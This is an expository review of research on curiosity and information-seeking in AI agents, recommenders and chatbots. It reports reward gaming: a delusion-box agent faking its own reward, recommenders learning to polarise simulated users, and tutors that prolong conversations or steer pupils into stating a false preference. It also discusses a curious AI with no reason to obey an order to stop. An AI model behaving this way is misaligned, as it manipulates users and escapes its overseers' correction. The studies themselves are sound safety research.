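Fully describing a complicated environment can take an enormous or even infinite number of bits, so an agent that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its whole lifetime on irrelevant facts. Lu and colleagues call this the "curse of curiosity". They recommend giving the agent a learning target that requires relatively few bits and still allows it to perform well.

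The information an agent seeks can differ from the information it should remember. Suppose an agent is trying to find which of several coins lands heads most often. If it stores only the probability that each coin is the best, it can't tell how much to adjust those probabilities after another toss. Two coins might be equally likely to be the best after two tosses each or after a thousand each, and one more heads should change the probabilities a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second. The agent therefore needs to keep a count of heads and tails for every coin. But it has no reason to toss an obviously bad coin just to learn more precisely how often it lands heads. Lu and colleagues use the term *environment proxy* for what the agent tries to retain knowledge about, to distinguish it from the learning target.

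They illustrate the benefit of a coarser target with 5,000 slot machines, whose average payouts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Identifying the best machine takes log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3, bits. The agent could instead look for the first machine on the list whose average payout is within some margin ε of the best. If ε is 0.1, about one machine in ten qualifies, so the first one is usually near the top of the list and identifying it takes only about 4.7 bits.

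Lu and colleagues simulated this with 1,000 plays per run, too few to try every machine even once. Their agent used *Thompson sampling*. Before each play, it drew one set of payouts at random from those it considered plausible, then chose the machine that would be its target if those payouts were correct. With thousands of untried machines, some always look excellent in such a draw, so an agent looking for the best machine keeps trying new ones. The researchers measured *regret*, the reward an agent misses by not always choosing the best action. As they raised ε from zero, regret fell rapidly at first, then rose once the agent was settling for machines that were too poor.

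A coarser target doesn't help if only one machine gives any reward, because the agent still can't do better than trying them all. When a coarser target does help, the designer still has to choose the margin ε that counts as good enough, and ε is measured in the reward the designer chose.

### How much a bit is worth

Once an agent has a learning target, it must decide how much reward to give up in order to learn about it. *Information-directed sampling* is a rule for making that choice. At each step, the agent picks the action with the smallest value of:

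(expected regret)² / (expected information gain about the learning target)

Lu and colleagues call this the *information ratio*. A low ratio means that the agent is getting its information cheaply. Here is an invented example in which a fitness assistant has three possible actions and could have either of two targets:

| Action | Expected regret | Bits about the best plan | Ratio | Bits about the user in general | Ratio |
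|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend its current favourite plan | 2 | 0.1 | 40 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Recommend an untried plan | 3 | 0.5 | **18** | 0.6 | 15 |
| Ask for the user's life story | 5 | 0.2 | 125 | 5 | **5** |

If the assistant is trying to learn which plan is best, it recommends the untried plan. If it is trying to learn everything about the user, asking for a life story has the lowest ratio, even though it has the highest regret and reveals little about which plan would work.

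The full rule also allows the agent to choose between actions at random, and Lu and colleagues explain that it never needs to mix more than two. When the target is the best plan, no mixture has a lower ratio than recommending the untried plan. When the target is everything about the user, the assistant can lower its ratio from 5 to 4.7 by asking for the life story 58% of the time and recommending its favourite plan otherwise.

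The square in the ratio comes from a theorem that limits an agent's total regret, provided that its uncertainty about the target never grows:

total regret ≤ √(bits needed for the target × sum of the information ratios) + regret from acting on the target

A coarse target takes fewer bits to learn but increases the last term, because the agent would lose some reward even if it learned the target perfectly. The ratios measure how much reward the agent gives up to gain information.

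An agent that considers only the next observation can miss information that takes several steps to reach. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the agent has to make the same choice many times in a row, passing up a small reward each time, to find out whether there is a large reward at the end. It needs only one bit of information, but the early steps give it none. If reaching the end takes 20 correct choices, an agent that picks at random gets there about once in a million attempts. A version of information-directed sampling that takes later rewards into account needs far fewer attempts.

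### Letting the agent choose its own target

A designer who doesn't understand an environment may choose a bad learning target, so Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent compute its own target. They borrow from *rate-distortion theory*, which studies how much a file can shrink before it loses too much quality. The *rate* is the number of bits kept, and the *distortion* measures the lost quality.

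For an agent, the rate is the number of bits it must learn about its environment to identify a target action, and the distortion is how much worse that action is than the best one. At each step, the agent looks for the target that minimises:

information needed + β × expected (reward of the best action − reward of the target action)²

The designer sets β. When β is zero, the agent's target requires no information. As β grows, the target approaches the best possible action. The agent recomputes its target as it learns, using the standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

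We can apply this to the assistant that has to recommend running or swimming. It could aim to always recommend swimming, which requires no information. But 70% of users have healthy knees and would have scored 6 points more from running, so the expected squared loss is 0.7 × 36 = 25.2. Or it could aim to recommend running to users with healthy knees and swimming to the rest, which requires 0.88 bits of information and has zero expected loss. Of these two targets, it should choose the second, and learn about the user's knees, if β is above 0.035.

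The agent chooses this target itself, but it measures the loss using the reward its designer gave it. If that reward is minutes of conversation, as in the earlier example, ignoring the knee causes no distortion, so the agent will leave knees out of its target whatever the value of β. It will include loneliness if β is high enough.

In their other 2021 paper, Arumugam and Van Roy combine self-chosen targets with information-directed sampling, so the agent also learns about its target efficiently. They leave the measure of distortion unspecified in the general theory and later use the performance shortfall. A designer could use something else, such as harm to the user, but would have to be able to measure it.

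### Matching a desired future

So far, an agent has sought information either to earn some other reward or because its designer added a reward for information. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, ask whether a drive to explore can follow from the form of the objective itself. They describe goals as a *desire distribution*, p̃(o), which gives a higher probability to observations the agent should prefer. The agent also has a prediction, p(o | a), of what it will observe if it takes the actions a. They then compare two objectives:

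- An *evidence objective* maximises the average of ln p̃(o) over the predicted observations. If p̃(o) is proportional to e raised to the power of the reward, this is the same as maximising expected reward.
- A *divergence objective* minimises the KL divergence between p(o | a) and p̃(o), so that the predicted future matches the desired one.

Suppose an agent's desire distribution gives tea a probability of 70% and coffee 30%, and the agent decides which drink arrives. Under the evidence objective, it always orders tea, while under the divergence objective it orders tea 70% of the time and coffee 30%. Millidge and his co-authors suggest that this could explain what psychologists call probability matching. When one option is rewarded 90% of the time and another 10%, people often pick the worse option about one time in ten.

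The drive to explore comes from expanding the divergence:

divergence = −(entropy of predicted observations) − (evidence objective)

To minimise the divergence, the agent has to raise the evidence objective and also keep its predicted observations varied. Part of the entropy of those observations is noise, which would remain even if the agent knew all the hidden facts behind what it sees. The rest is the information that the observations give about those facts. Unlike the evidence objective, a divergence objective therefore includes a bonus for information, even if the agent will never use it.

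An agent that maximises expected reward still has reason to seek information when the answer could improve a later choice. The formulas don't show this because they assume the agent chooses all its actions in advance and so can't respond to what it learns. Millidge and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the evidence objective effectively requires an agent to minimise information gain. If an agent desires tea and coffee equally, the evidence objective gives the same score to a guarantee of tea as to an even chance of tea or coffee, so the agent is indifferent to the information rather than averse to it.

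The divergence objective doesn't favour information over noise, either. Suppose an agent desires heads and tails equally, and can either toss a coin it knows is fair or look at a coin somebody has already tossed. Only looking reveals a hidden fact, but the agent predicts heads with a probability of 50% in both cases, so the divergence is the same. The objective also doesn't supply the desire distribution. If an operator builds it from engagement figures, the agent will explore different ways of producing the engagement the operator desires.

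### Knowledge-seeking agents and the delusion box

An agent could also have knowledge as its only goal. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, proposed one that needs neither a teacher nor a reward. It is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run exactly. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. The knowledge-seeking agent reasons the same way, but its goal is to rule out as many possible environments as it can. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey of such agents, their implementations differ only in the utility function.

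In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, used a thought experiment to argue that this goal has an unusual advantage. They gave four agents access to a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it:

- An agent that maximises reward sets the box to show the highest possible reward. If it otherwise expects an average reward of 0.5 out of 1, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists.
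- An agent with a goal defined by what it observes uses the box to produce those observations.
- An agent rewarded for correct predictions makes the box output something predictable.
- An agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because the box would hide the parts of the world it hasn't learned about.

In an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau offered the intuition that an agent can fake a reward but not new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own observations.

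Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" and "arguments", not full proofs. Their result about the knowledge-seeking agent concerns an idealised version that already knows the true environment, though they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. In environments that can also alter an agent's code, the reward-maximising agent comes to resemble an agent whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent still behaves as they expected, but the threat of death makes it more timid.

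The 2011 agent also had a flaw, which Orseau described in the interview. It worked only in environments without randomness, and elsewhere it could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau et al., 2013) corrected this by rewarding the agent for changes in its beliefs about which environment it is in. Each toss of a coin that it knows is fair surprises it a little, but heads is equally likely in every environment it still considers possible, so the toss leaves those beliefs unchanged and earns no reward. The paper also shows that the new agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps.

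### Is curiosity a safe goal?

Elon Musk made a practical proposal along these lines when he introduced his company xAI in July 2023. He argued that the safest AI would be as curious and truthful as possible, because to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Fortune, 2023). He said the other planets and moons in the solar system, even taken together, were probably less interesting than humanity. He preferred curiosity to programming an AI with morality, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

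The blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well. An AI that found people interesting might make half of them suffer as a control group, or scan everyone and study simulations of them. It might also move on to another subject once it had learned what it wanted to know about human flourishing.

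The mathematics of information gain supports this last point, because an agent cannot expect to gain more information about a fixed target than its initial uncertainty about that target. If an agent starts with a million bits of uncertainty about human behaviour, each bit it learns leaves fewer to learn, and once it has learned them all, humans have no value to it as a source of information about that behaviour. Its interest could last forever if its initial uncertainty were infinite, but people would still have to compete with every other source of information.

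The best reply I can construct for Musk's side starts from Orseau's work.

Orseau's work on knowledge-seeking agents predates the exchange and addresses two of Alexander's other worries. One was that an AI might replace people with random noise, because noise is more complex by some definitions. Orseau's 2013 agent gains nothing from noise. The other was that an AI might empty the solar system to be certain of everything in it. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent rewarded for perfect prediction might get trapped always observing the same thing, but that a knowledge-seeking agent places no value on that. A defender of Musk's plan could add that people are an irreplaceable source of information, so an agent that plans far ahead would be careful not to destroy them.

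This reply doesn't answer the point about fruit flies. The agent's utility function doesn't refer to anyone's welfare, so even if the agent keeps people alive, it has a reason only to keep them informative. A cruel experiment would score higher than leaving them alone if it taught the agent more. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly objects that happy, healthy, free humans are not an especially efficient way to produce truths.

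Alexander also doubted that developers could give an AI this goal. If they reward it for acting curious, it may learn any of several goals that fit the same behaviour. For example, it might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would complicate the world it was studying. Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after the company instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The incident shows that a developer's instructions can have very bad unintended effects, but it's weak evidence about curiosity as a final goal, because nobody has shown that Grok had one.

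Alexander thought that understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it wasn't the whole plan for making the AI safe. He preferred an AI that follows orders, since its owner could tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. An AI whose only final goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey the order to stop unless obeying taught it something.

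## Simulations: curious agents in games and recommenders with artificial users

Researchers have trained agents in video games and other small simulated worlds with curiosity as their only reward. This reward is usually prediction error, so an agent gets more of it for observations it failed to predict. Simulations are easy to repeat, so researchers can change the reward or the surroundings and see how the agent's behaviour changes.

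### Playing games without a score

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, used this reward to help an agent navigate a map in the game Doom. The agent had up to 2,100 steps to find a vest somewhere in nine rooms, and earned one point for reaching it. Starting 270 steps away by the best route, an agent that explored only by occasional random moves never learned to find the vest. With the curiosity reward added, it learned to find it every time. From 350 steps away, the curious agent reached a perfect score in 66% of training runs, though the researchers ran each method only three times.

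The researchers trained a network to look at two consecutive images and guess which action the agent had taken between them. The network has to represent whatever the agent's actions affect, but it doesn't need to represent things like leaves blowing in the wind. The agent's reward was its error in predicting this representation. If the reward had been its error in predicting every pixel, the agent might have watched the leaves indefinitely, because it could never predict where each one would go. When the researchers replaced 40% of the picture with white noise, their agent still got a perfect score, while one that predicted pixels did much worse than it had without the noise.

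Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with no reward from the game. It got through more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies on the way. They suggest it learned this because dying sends the agent back to scenes it can already predict. It never got past a pit at 38% of the level, which takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. On the third level, extra training on curiosity reduced the average distance the agent covered from 319 to 97.5. It kept getting stuck at a hard spot, and by then it could predict everything before that spot, so it had almost no reward left to learn from.

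Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They hid the score and the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the real goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent could score well just by trying to stay alive. The better version of their curious agent still outscored a randomly acting one in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks gets harder to predict as the ball knocks more of them out, so an agent seeking surprises also collects points. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, neither was rewarded for winning, and their rallies grew so long that the game emulator broke.

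Burda and colleagues think curiosity did well because game designers arrange for good players to keep seeing new things, which makes prediction error a decent proxy for the score. It is not a decent proxy in a few games, such as Ice Hockey, where the curious agents did worse than random ones.

### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues built an environment with an endless supply of surprises, because none of these games had one. They started with a maze of nine rooms, where the agent earned a point for reaching the room furthest from its start. Agents without the curiosity reward never found that room, while agents with it usually learned to get there every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

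The television's pictures are as random as coin tosses, so they never become predictable and the agent keeps earning a reward for changing the channel. The network that helped Pathak and colleagues' agent ignore white noise doesn't solve this problem. It is trained to recognise the agent's own actions, and changing the channel is one of them, so representing the screen helps the network recognise it. *CIG* (2026) still uses this kind of television as a test. The agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears, and it can watch the screen instead of fetching keys or crossing rooms.

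Burda and colleagues reported how often agents reached the goal, which is only indirect evidence that the television attracted them. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) measured where agents spent their time. In one room of a four-room maze, the agent's observations included a random number that changed at every step. An agent rewarded for unfamiliar observations spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as an agent trained only to reach a given goal.

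The first agent also visited 91% of the possible states, compared with 36% for the second. Many of the states the first agent visited were the same places with a different random number, so the 91% overstates how much it explored. The noise harmed task performance less than the difference in time might suggest. It reduced the first agent's success rate by about 11% and the second's by about 8%.

One possible fix is to reward learning progress instead of error. Pathak and colleagues considered this in 2017 but knew of no practical way to measure progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes a method that uses two networks. The first predicts the next observation, and the second estimates what the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the old error minus the logarithm of the new one. If an update cuts the squared error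 for a corridor from 0.8 to 0.2, the reward is about 1.4. For a television showing noise, the error is about the same before and after the update, so the reward is close to zero.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In their experiments, the agent explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher in noisy Atari games than agents using earlier methods. Some of those methods estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it, while others reward observations that differ from the ones in memory. Hou and colleagues argue that these methods need either a lot of data or strong assumptions about the environment, so noise dominates early exploration.

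The method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) also coped with noise. Its agent covered every square of a 256-by-256 grid that included a noisy region.

### Recommenders that polarise their users

In the maze, the agent seeks out whatever it is worst at predicting, because that earns the most reward. A recommender usually has the opposite incentive, since it earns reward when people reliably click on what it shows them. Its control incentive on people's opinions may lead it to make people more predictable instead of learning more about them. Changing people takes time to increase its reward, so a recommender has more reason to do it if it plans further ahead.

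In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) tested this with a recommender that shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, and earns a point per click. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The recommender discounts future clicks by only 0.1% per step, so a click at the end counts almost as much as one at the start.

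They trained it on five artificial users, each defined by three probabilities of clicking. The "strong left" user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users respond to left-wing articles in the same way, and centrists' probabilities don't change.

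Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article by a tenth of its current value. If the recommender shows this user 30 left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, it can expect only 0.7 clicks from those, but they raise the chance from 40% to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 left-wing articles then bring in about 17 clicks, for a total of about 18. A recommender that considered only the next click would never show the right-wing articles.

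The recommender learned by *Q-learning*, a method that uses trial and error to estimate the total future reward of each action in each situation. It observed only how many articles of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked on, not the user's probabilities. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the users' politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for a quarter of the session, and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists centrist articles. It used the same strategy on four users who weren't in its training.

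The first quarter of the session is a clear example of curiosity serving engagement. The recommender gathers information about the user's politics and uses it to work out which articles will polarise them.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations didn't affect people's preferences. Kenton and colleagues propose a similar definition of an agent. The centrist user in the experiment allows a similar comparison, because recommendations don't change centrists and the recommender didn't try to change them.

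They also compared it with a crude alternative, which recommends articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with whichever source has the best record. The alternative earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because the training repeatedly settled on deliberate polarisation even though it earned few extra clicks over a safer policy. But the comparison isn't entirely clean, because about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so the alternative also polarises its users to some extent.

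### Short-sighted training is not a guarantee

If planning ahead causes the problem, a designer could try to make the recommender consider only its next prediction. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this can fail. They define *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as when a recommender changes who uses it and what its users like. They call an incentive to cause such a change *hidden* if the algorithm, as trained, would not learn to act on it.

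One of their tests is a game that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns the agent half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but one point less in the next. An agent trained only on its immediate reward should defect, and ordinary agents of this kind almost always did.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, in which many agents learn in parallel and, at regular intervals, copies of the best-scoring 20% replace the worst-scoring 20%. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent still learned from its immediate reward, but cooperating raised its later rewards, which made the selection step more likely to copy it.

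Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the site shows someone an article, that type of user becomes more likely to return, in proportion to their interest in the article, and a little more interested in that type of article. The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict which article the current user will click on, not to consider later visits. In the version with population-based training, 20 recommenders learned in parallel, and every ten steps the more accurate ones replaced the less accurate ones.

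Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made the site's audience change faster and users' interests change faster and further. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Better predictions don't fully explain the extra change, because among equally accurate recommenders, selected ones caused more change than unselected ones once accuracy was above 60%, though they caused less at lower accuracy.

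A company could create the same pressure without population-based training. If it runs several short-sighted recommenders for a month and keeps the one that ends up with the most clicks, it may select one that has changed its users, even though none of the recommenders planned to.

Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the agents between copies of the environment, so that an agent that invested in one copy would leave the benefits to the next agent. In most cases this brought cooperation in the simple game back to nearly its original level, but it didn't noticeably reduce the changes on the simulated news site. The researchers think this is because the copies develop different audiences, so a recommender that suits one may not suit another.

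### Estimating and penalising the change

A designer could also leave the recommender free to plan ahead but penalize it for changing users' preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represent a user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. The user gets more from items that point the same way as their preferences. Users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the recommender to satisfy, so the recommender can influence their preferences by changing what they expect to see.

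The researchers simulated users whose preferences are points on a circle, and made users at some points more predictable than at others. When choosing between an item that matches their preferences perfectly and one at right angles to them, users at one point pick the matching item 73% of the time, and users at another pick it 98% of the time. A recommender can get more engagement by moving users' preferences to the second point, whatever they liked originally.

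Carroll and colleagues trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They then scored the items users chose against the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and what the researchers call "natural" preferences, which are those the users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
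|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | **7.49** | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | **6.21** | **4.57** |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users to one part of the circle. The items those users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by the standards they started with. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly.

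The penalised recommender had to do well on all three scores, weighted equally. Users' preferences then stayed much closer to where they would otherwise have been, but engagement was 30% lower than without the penalty. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, but I doubt an operator who earns money from engagement would agree.

A real operator can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users had seen and chosen, and used it to predict how users would respond to a new recommender. When they trained a penalised recommender on this model instead of on the simulated users themselves, its combined score fell only from 16.05 to 15.52. The model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's score, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but still ranked the penalised one higher. The method needs a formula for how people choose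 between items given their preferences, which would be hard to get right for real users.

Random recommendations are a rough substitute for having no recommender, but they allow for people's interests changing on their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system tied to an old model of someone's preferences would keep withholding political articles after the person had become interested in politics. Carroll and colleagues' penalty reduces that problem. But it would also discourage a recommender from introducing people to things they'd be glad to have found and wouldn't have found through random recommendations.

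### Did the researchers build in the answer?

In all three studies, the researchers wrote the rules for how the simulated users change, and under those rules an algorithm could get more reward by changing the users. The algorithms were designed to find actions that increase reward, so it is not very surprising that they found ways to change users.

The researchers largely accept this. Krueger and colleagues write that shifts happen in their news site "by construction", and that the experiment is meant to show how a different training method can increase them. This is a good reply, because the rules for users are the same with and without population-based training, so those rules can't explain the difference between the two. But the results were consistent only when the site began with a fairly even mix of users and the audience changed faster than individual interests.

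Kasirzadeh and Evans say they wanted to test whether a standard algorithm would exploit an opportunity to polarise people, not to model polarisation in detail. They based the opportunity on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more partisan. They acknowledge that their experiment reveals less about how tampering would look in a real system, and suggest repeating it with more complex users and the deep Q-learning used in industry. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that this won't be true of every real setting.

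I think the simulations show that a recommender can learn to exploit changeable users through ordinary training, without being told to look for a way to do so. The result depends heavily on how changeable real people are, which the simulations can't show. The strong-left user in the example clicks on right-wing articles less often, so over 30 recommendations these articles increase total clicks only if each one raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by more than about 2.6% of its current value.

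Real users may change much less than this, but they also see far more than 30 posts. Over 300 recommendations, the threshold falls to about 0.25%. An effect that small would be hard to detect among ordinary variations in clicking, though a recommender with data from millions of users might be able to.

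## Training experiments: rewarding chatbots for what they find out about users

The simulated recommenders could only choose between a few kinds of item, and their users were little more than sets of numbers. Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train chatbots, with a second language model playing the user. These chatbots can ask any question, and their designers can reward them for what they find out.

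### A tutor that gets to know its pupil

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor to teach simulated pupils topics such as the circulatory system. Each pupil was a small language model instructed to prefer either stories or hands-on activities, and the tutor didn't know which. The tutor received a reward for the quality of the lesson only at the end of the conversation, which gave it little indication of whether an early question had been worthwhile. The researchers therefore added a reward at every turn for learning about the pupil.

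To calculate this reward, the researchers used a *classifier*, a model that sorts things into categories. After each turn, it estimated from the conversation so far how likely the pupil was to prefer each style. The researchers had assigned the preferences, so they could check the estimates against them.

Let p be the probability that the classifier gives to the pupil's true preference after a turn, and H the entropy of its estimate in bits. Wan and colleagues list six possible rewards:

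| Reward | Formula for one turn |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | p − ½ |
| Improvement in accuracy | new p − old p |
| Improvement in log accuracy | log(new p) − log(old p) |
| Certainty | 1 − H |
| Improvement in certainty | old H − new H |
| Change in belief | KL divergence between the new and old estimates |

The three accuracy rewards use the pupil's true preference. The other three depend only on the classifier's estimates, so they can reward a tutor for making the classifier confident of something false.

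A larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then compared pairs of lessons and judged separately which one adapted better to the pupil's preference and which was the better lesson. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each tutor won against a baseline tutor, which had the same training without the curiosity reward. Wan and colleagues report no win rates for improvement in certainty.

| Reward | Personalisation, all pupils | Pupils who prefer stories | Pupils who prefer activities | Lesson quality |
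|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in accuracy | **75.25** | 94 | 56.5 | 40.25 |
| Improvement in log accuracy | 74 | **94.5** | 53.5 | 57.5 |
| Accuracy | 63 | 66.5 | 59.5 | 40.5 |
| Change in belief | 74 | 66.5 | 81.5 | 33 |
| Certainty | 48.25 | 0.5 | **96** | **64.75** |

All three accuracy rewards made the tutor better at adapting to its pupils. The tutor rewarded for improvement in accuracy learned to ask about the pupil's preference in its first message. The baseline tutor never learned to ask, and found out the preference mainly when a pupil happened to mention it.

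Of these three, only the tutor rewarded for improvement in log accuracy also beat the baseline on lesson quality. The baseline had an advantage on that measure because its reward model was trained on preferences collected with the same prompt the quality judge used. But the researchers chose which version of each tutor to test partly by lesson quality, which probably inflates the results a little.

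Some of the questions were also redundant. In two sample lessons, the tutor rewarded for log accuracy offers a hands-on activity, and the pupil replies that it usually learns better through stories or games. The tutor then asks how the pupil usually likes to learn. If the pupil repeats its preference, the classifier might become slightly more confident, which would slightly increase the tutor's reward.

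Neither comparison measured whether the pupils learned anything about the circulatory system.

Wan and colleagues also built a fitness task, in which a chatbot chooses one of eight exercise plans for a simulated user. Each user has 20 attributes, but only five affect which plan is right. The researchers wrote a scripted agent that first asks whether the user is at least 55 or has any physical limitations. If so, it then needs to ask only whether the user prefers to exercise indoors or outdoors. It never asks about pets or religion, because neither affects the plan. The agent chose the right plan 88% of the time, which shows the task is feasible. But the researchers give no success rate for a chatbot trained with the curiosity reward, so the evidence for that reward comes from the tutoring task.

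### Rewarding accuracy at every turn

A tutor rewarded for accuracy keeps earning after it has found out what the pupil prefers. Suppose the classifier starts at 50%, reaches 70% after the tutor's first question and 90% after its second, and then stays there:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true preference | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | |
| Accuracy reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **1.8** |
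| Improvement reward | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0.4** |

If the conversation continues for another five turns in which the tutor learns nothing more about the pupil, the accuracy reward rises from 1.8 to 3.8, while the improvement reward stays at 0.4. The accuracy reward therefore gives the tutor an incentive to prolong the conversation.

Wan and colleagues found that, as training went on, the conversations of the tutor rewarded for accuracy got longer, and fewer of them finished within the turn limit. The tutor rewarded for improvement in log accuracy didn't prolong its conversations. In a sample lesson, the accuracy-rewarded tutor asks how the pupil learns best. The pupil says it likes stories and games, and the tutor then suggests one story about bookworms after another. It's hard to tell what the lesson is about, but the pupil says it is learning a lot.

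The reward did not include conversation length. Sessions ran longer because the tutor was collecting the same reward again, but an operator might take the extra length as a sign that pupils enjoyed being understood.

The researchers say that longer conversations also lowered lesson quality. The tutor rewarded for log accuracy did beat the one rewarded for accuracy in 81.25% of quality comparisons. But the tutor rewarded for plain improvement in accuracy did no better against the baseline than the one rewarded for accuracy, so length can't be the whole explanation.

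A designer can also limit the problem by ending the curiosity reward early. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) simulated a health coach that earned a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about the user, but only in the first two turns. After that, the bonus gave the coach no reason to prolong the conversation.

### Becoming certain of the wrong thing

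The tutor rewarded for certainty failed in a different way. It beat the baseline on personalisation in 96% of comparisons when pupils preferred activities, but in only 0.5% when they preferred stories.

If the classifier assigns a 95% probability to a pupil preferring activities, the tutor earns a certainty reward of 0.71 bits whether or not the pupil does. Under the accuracy reward, the tutor would earn 0.45 if the classifier were right and lose 0.45 if it were wrong. A tutor can therefore earn the certainty reward while giving everyone the same hands-on lesson, as long as the conversation leads the classifier to assign a high probability to the pupil wanting it.

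In a sample conversation, a pupil says it loves stories and games. The tutor replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", as though the pupil had already stated that preference, and proposes experiments. The pupil agrees and says it learns best by doing things. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". It resembles the control incentive of a recommender that changes its users' opinions, except that the tutor only needs to change what the pupil says. The pupil's assigned preference stays the same.

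They blame the reward for lesson quality, which ignored each pupil's preferences. If that reward slightly favours hands-on activities, a tutor that can earn its certainty reward with either style earns more in total by choosing activities every time. The results fit this explanation. The baseline won 43.5% of personalisation comparisons against the tutor rewarded for improvement in accuracy when pupils preferred activities, but only 6% when they preferred stories.

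An operator could easily miss this failure. Averaged over both kinds of pupil, the tutor rewarded for certainty won 48.25% of personalisation comparisons with the baseline, which looks like a tie. It also did best of all the tutors in the study against the baseline on lesson quality, because the judge of quality didn't know what the pupil had wanted.

Ozolcer and Bae's bonus for the health coach has the same weakness. It rewards any fall in entropy, even if the coach becomes surer of the wrong answer. With the larger of the two bonuses they tried, the simulated users' success rate rose from 93.5% to 97%, and the coach settled on a user type in 5.9 turns instead of 6.4. But it identified the right type only 4.5% of the time, compared with 5% without the bonus. Random guessing among the four types would have been right about a quarter of the time. The coach's greater success probably didn't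 come from a better understanding of its users. Seven students used the real health coach, but the researchers tested the bonus only in simulation.

### Does the bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

Wan and colleagues call their improvement rewards a form of *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to help a system learn. They cite a theorem that a bonus of this kind doesn't change which policy is best. If the theorem applied, a designer could make a chatbot curious without worrying that it would neglect its main task to satisfy its curiosity.

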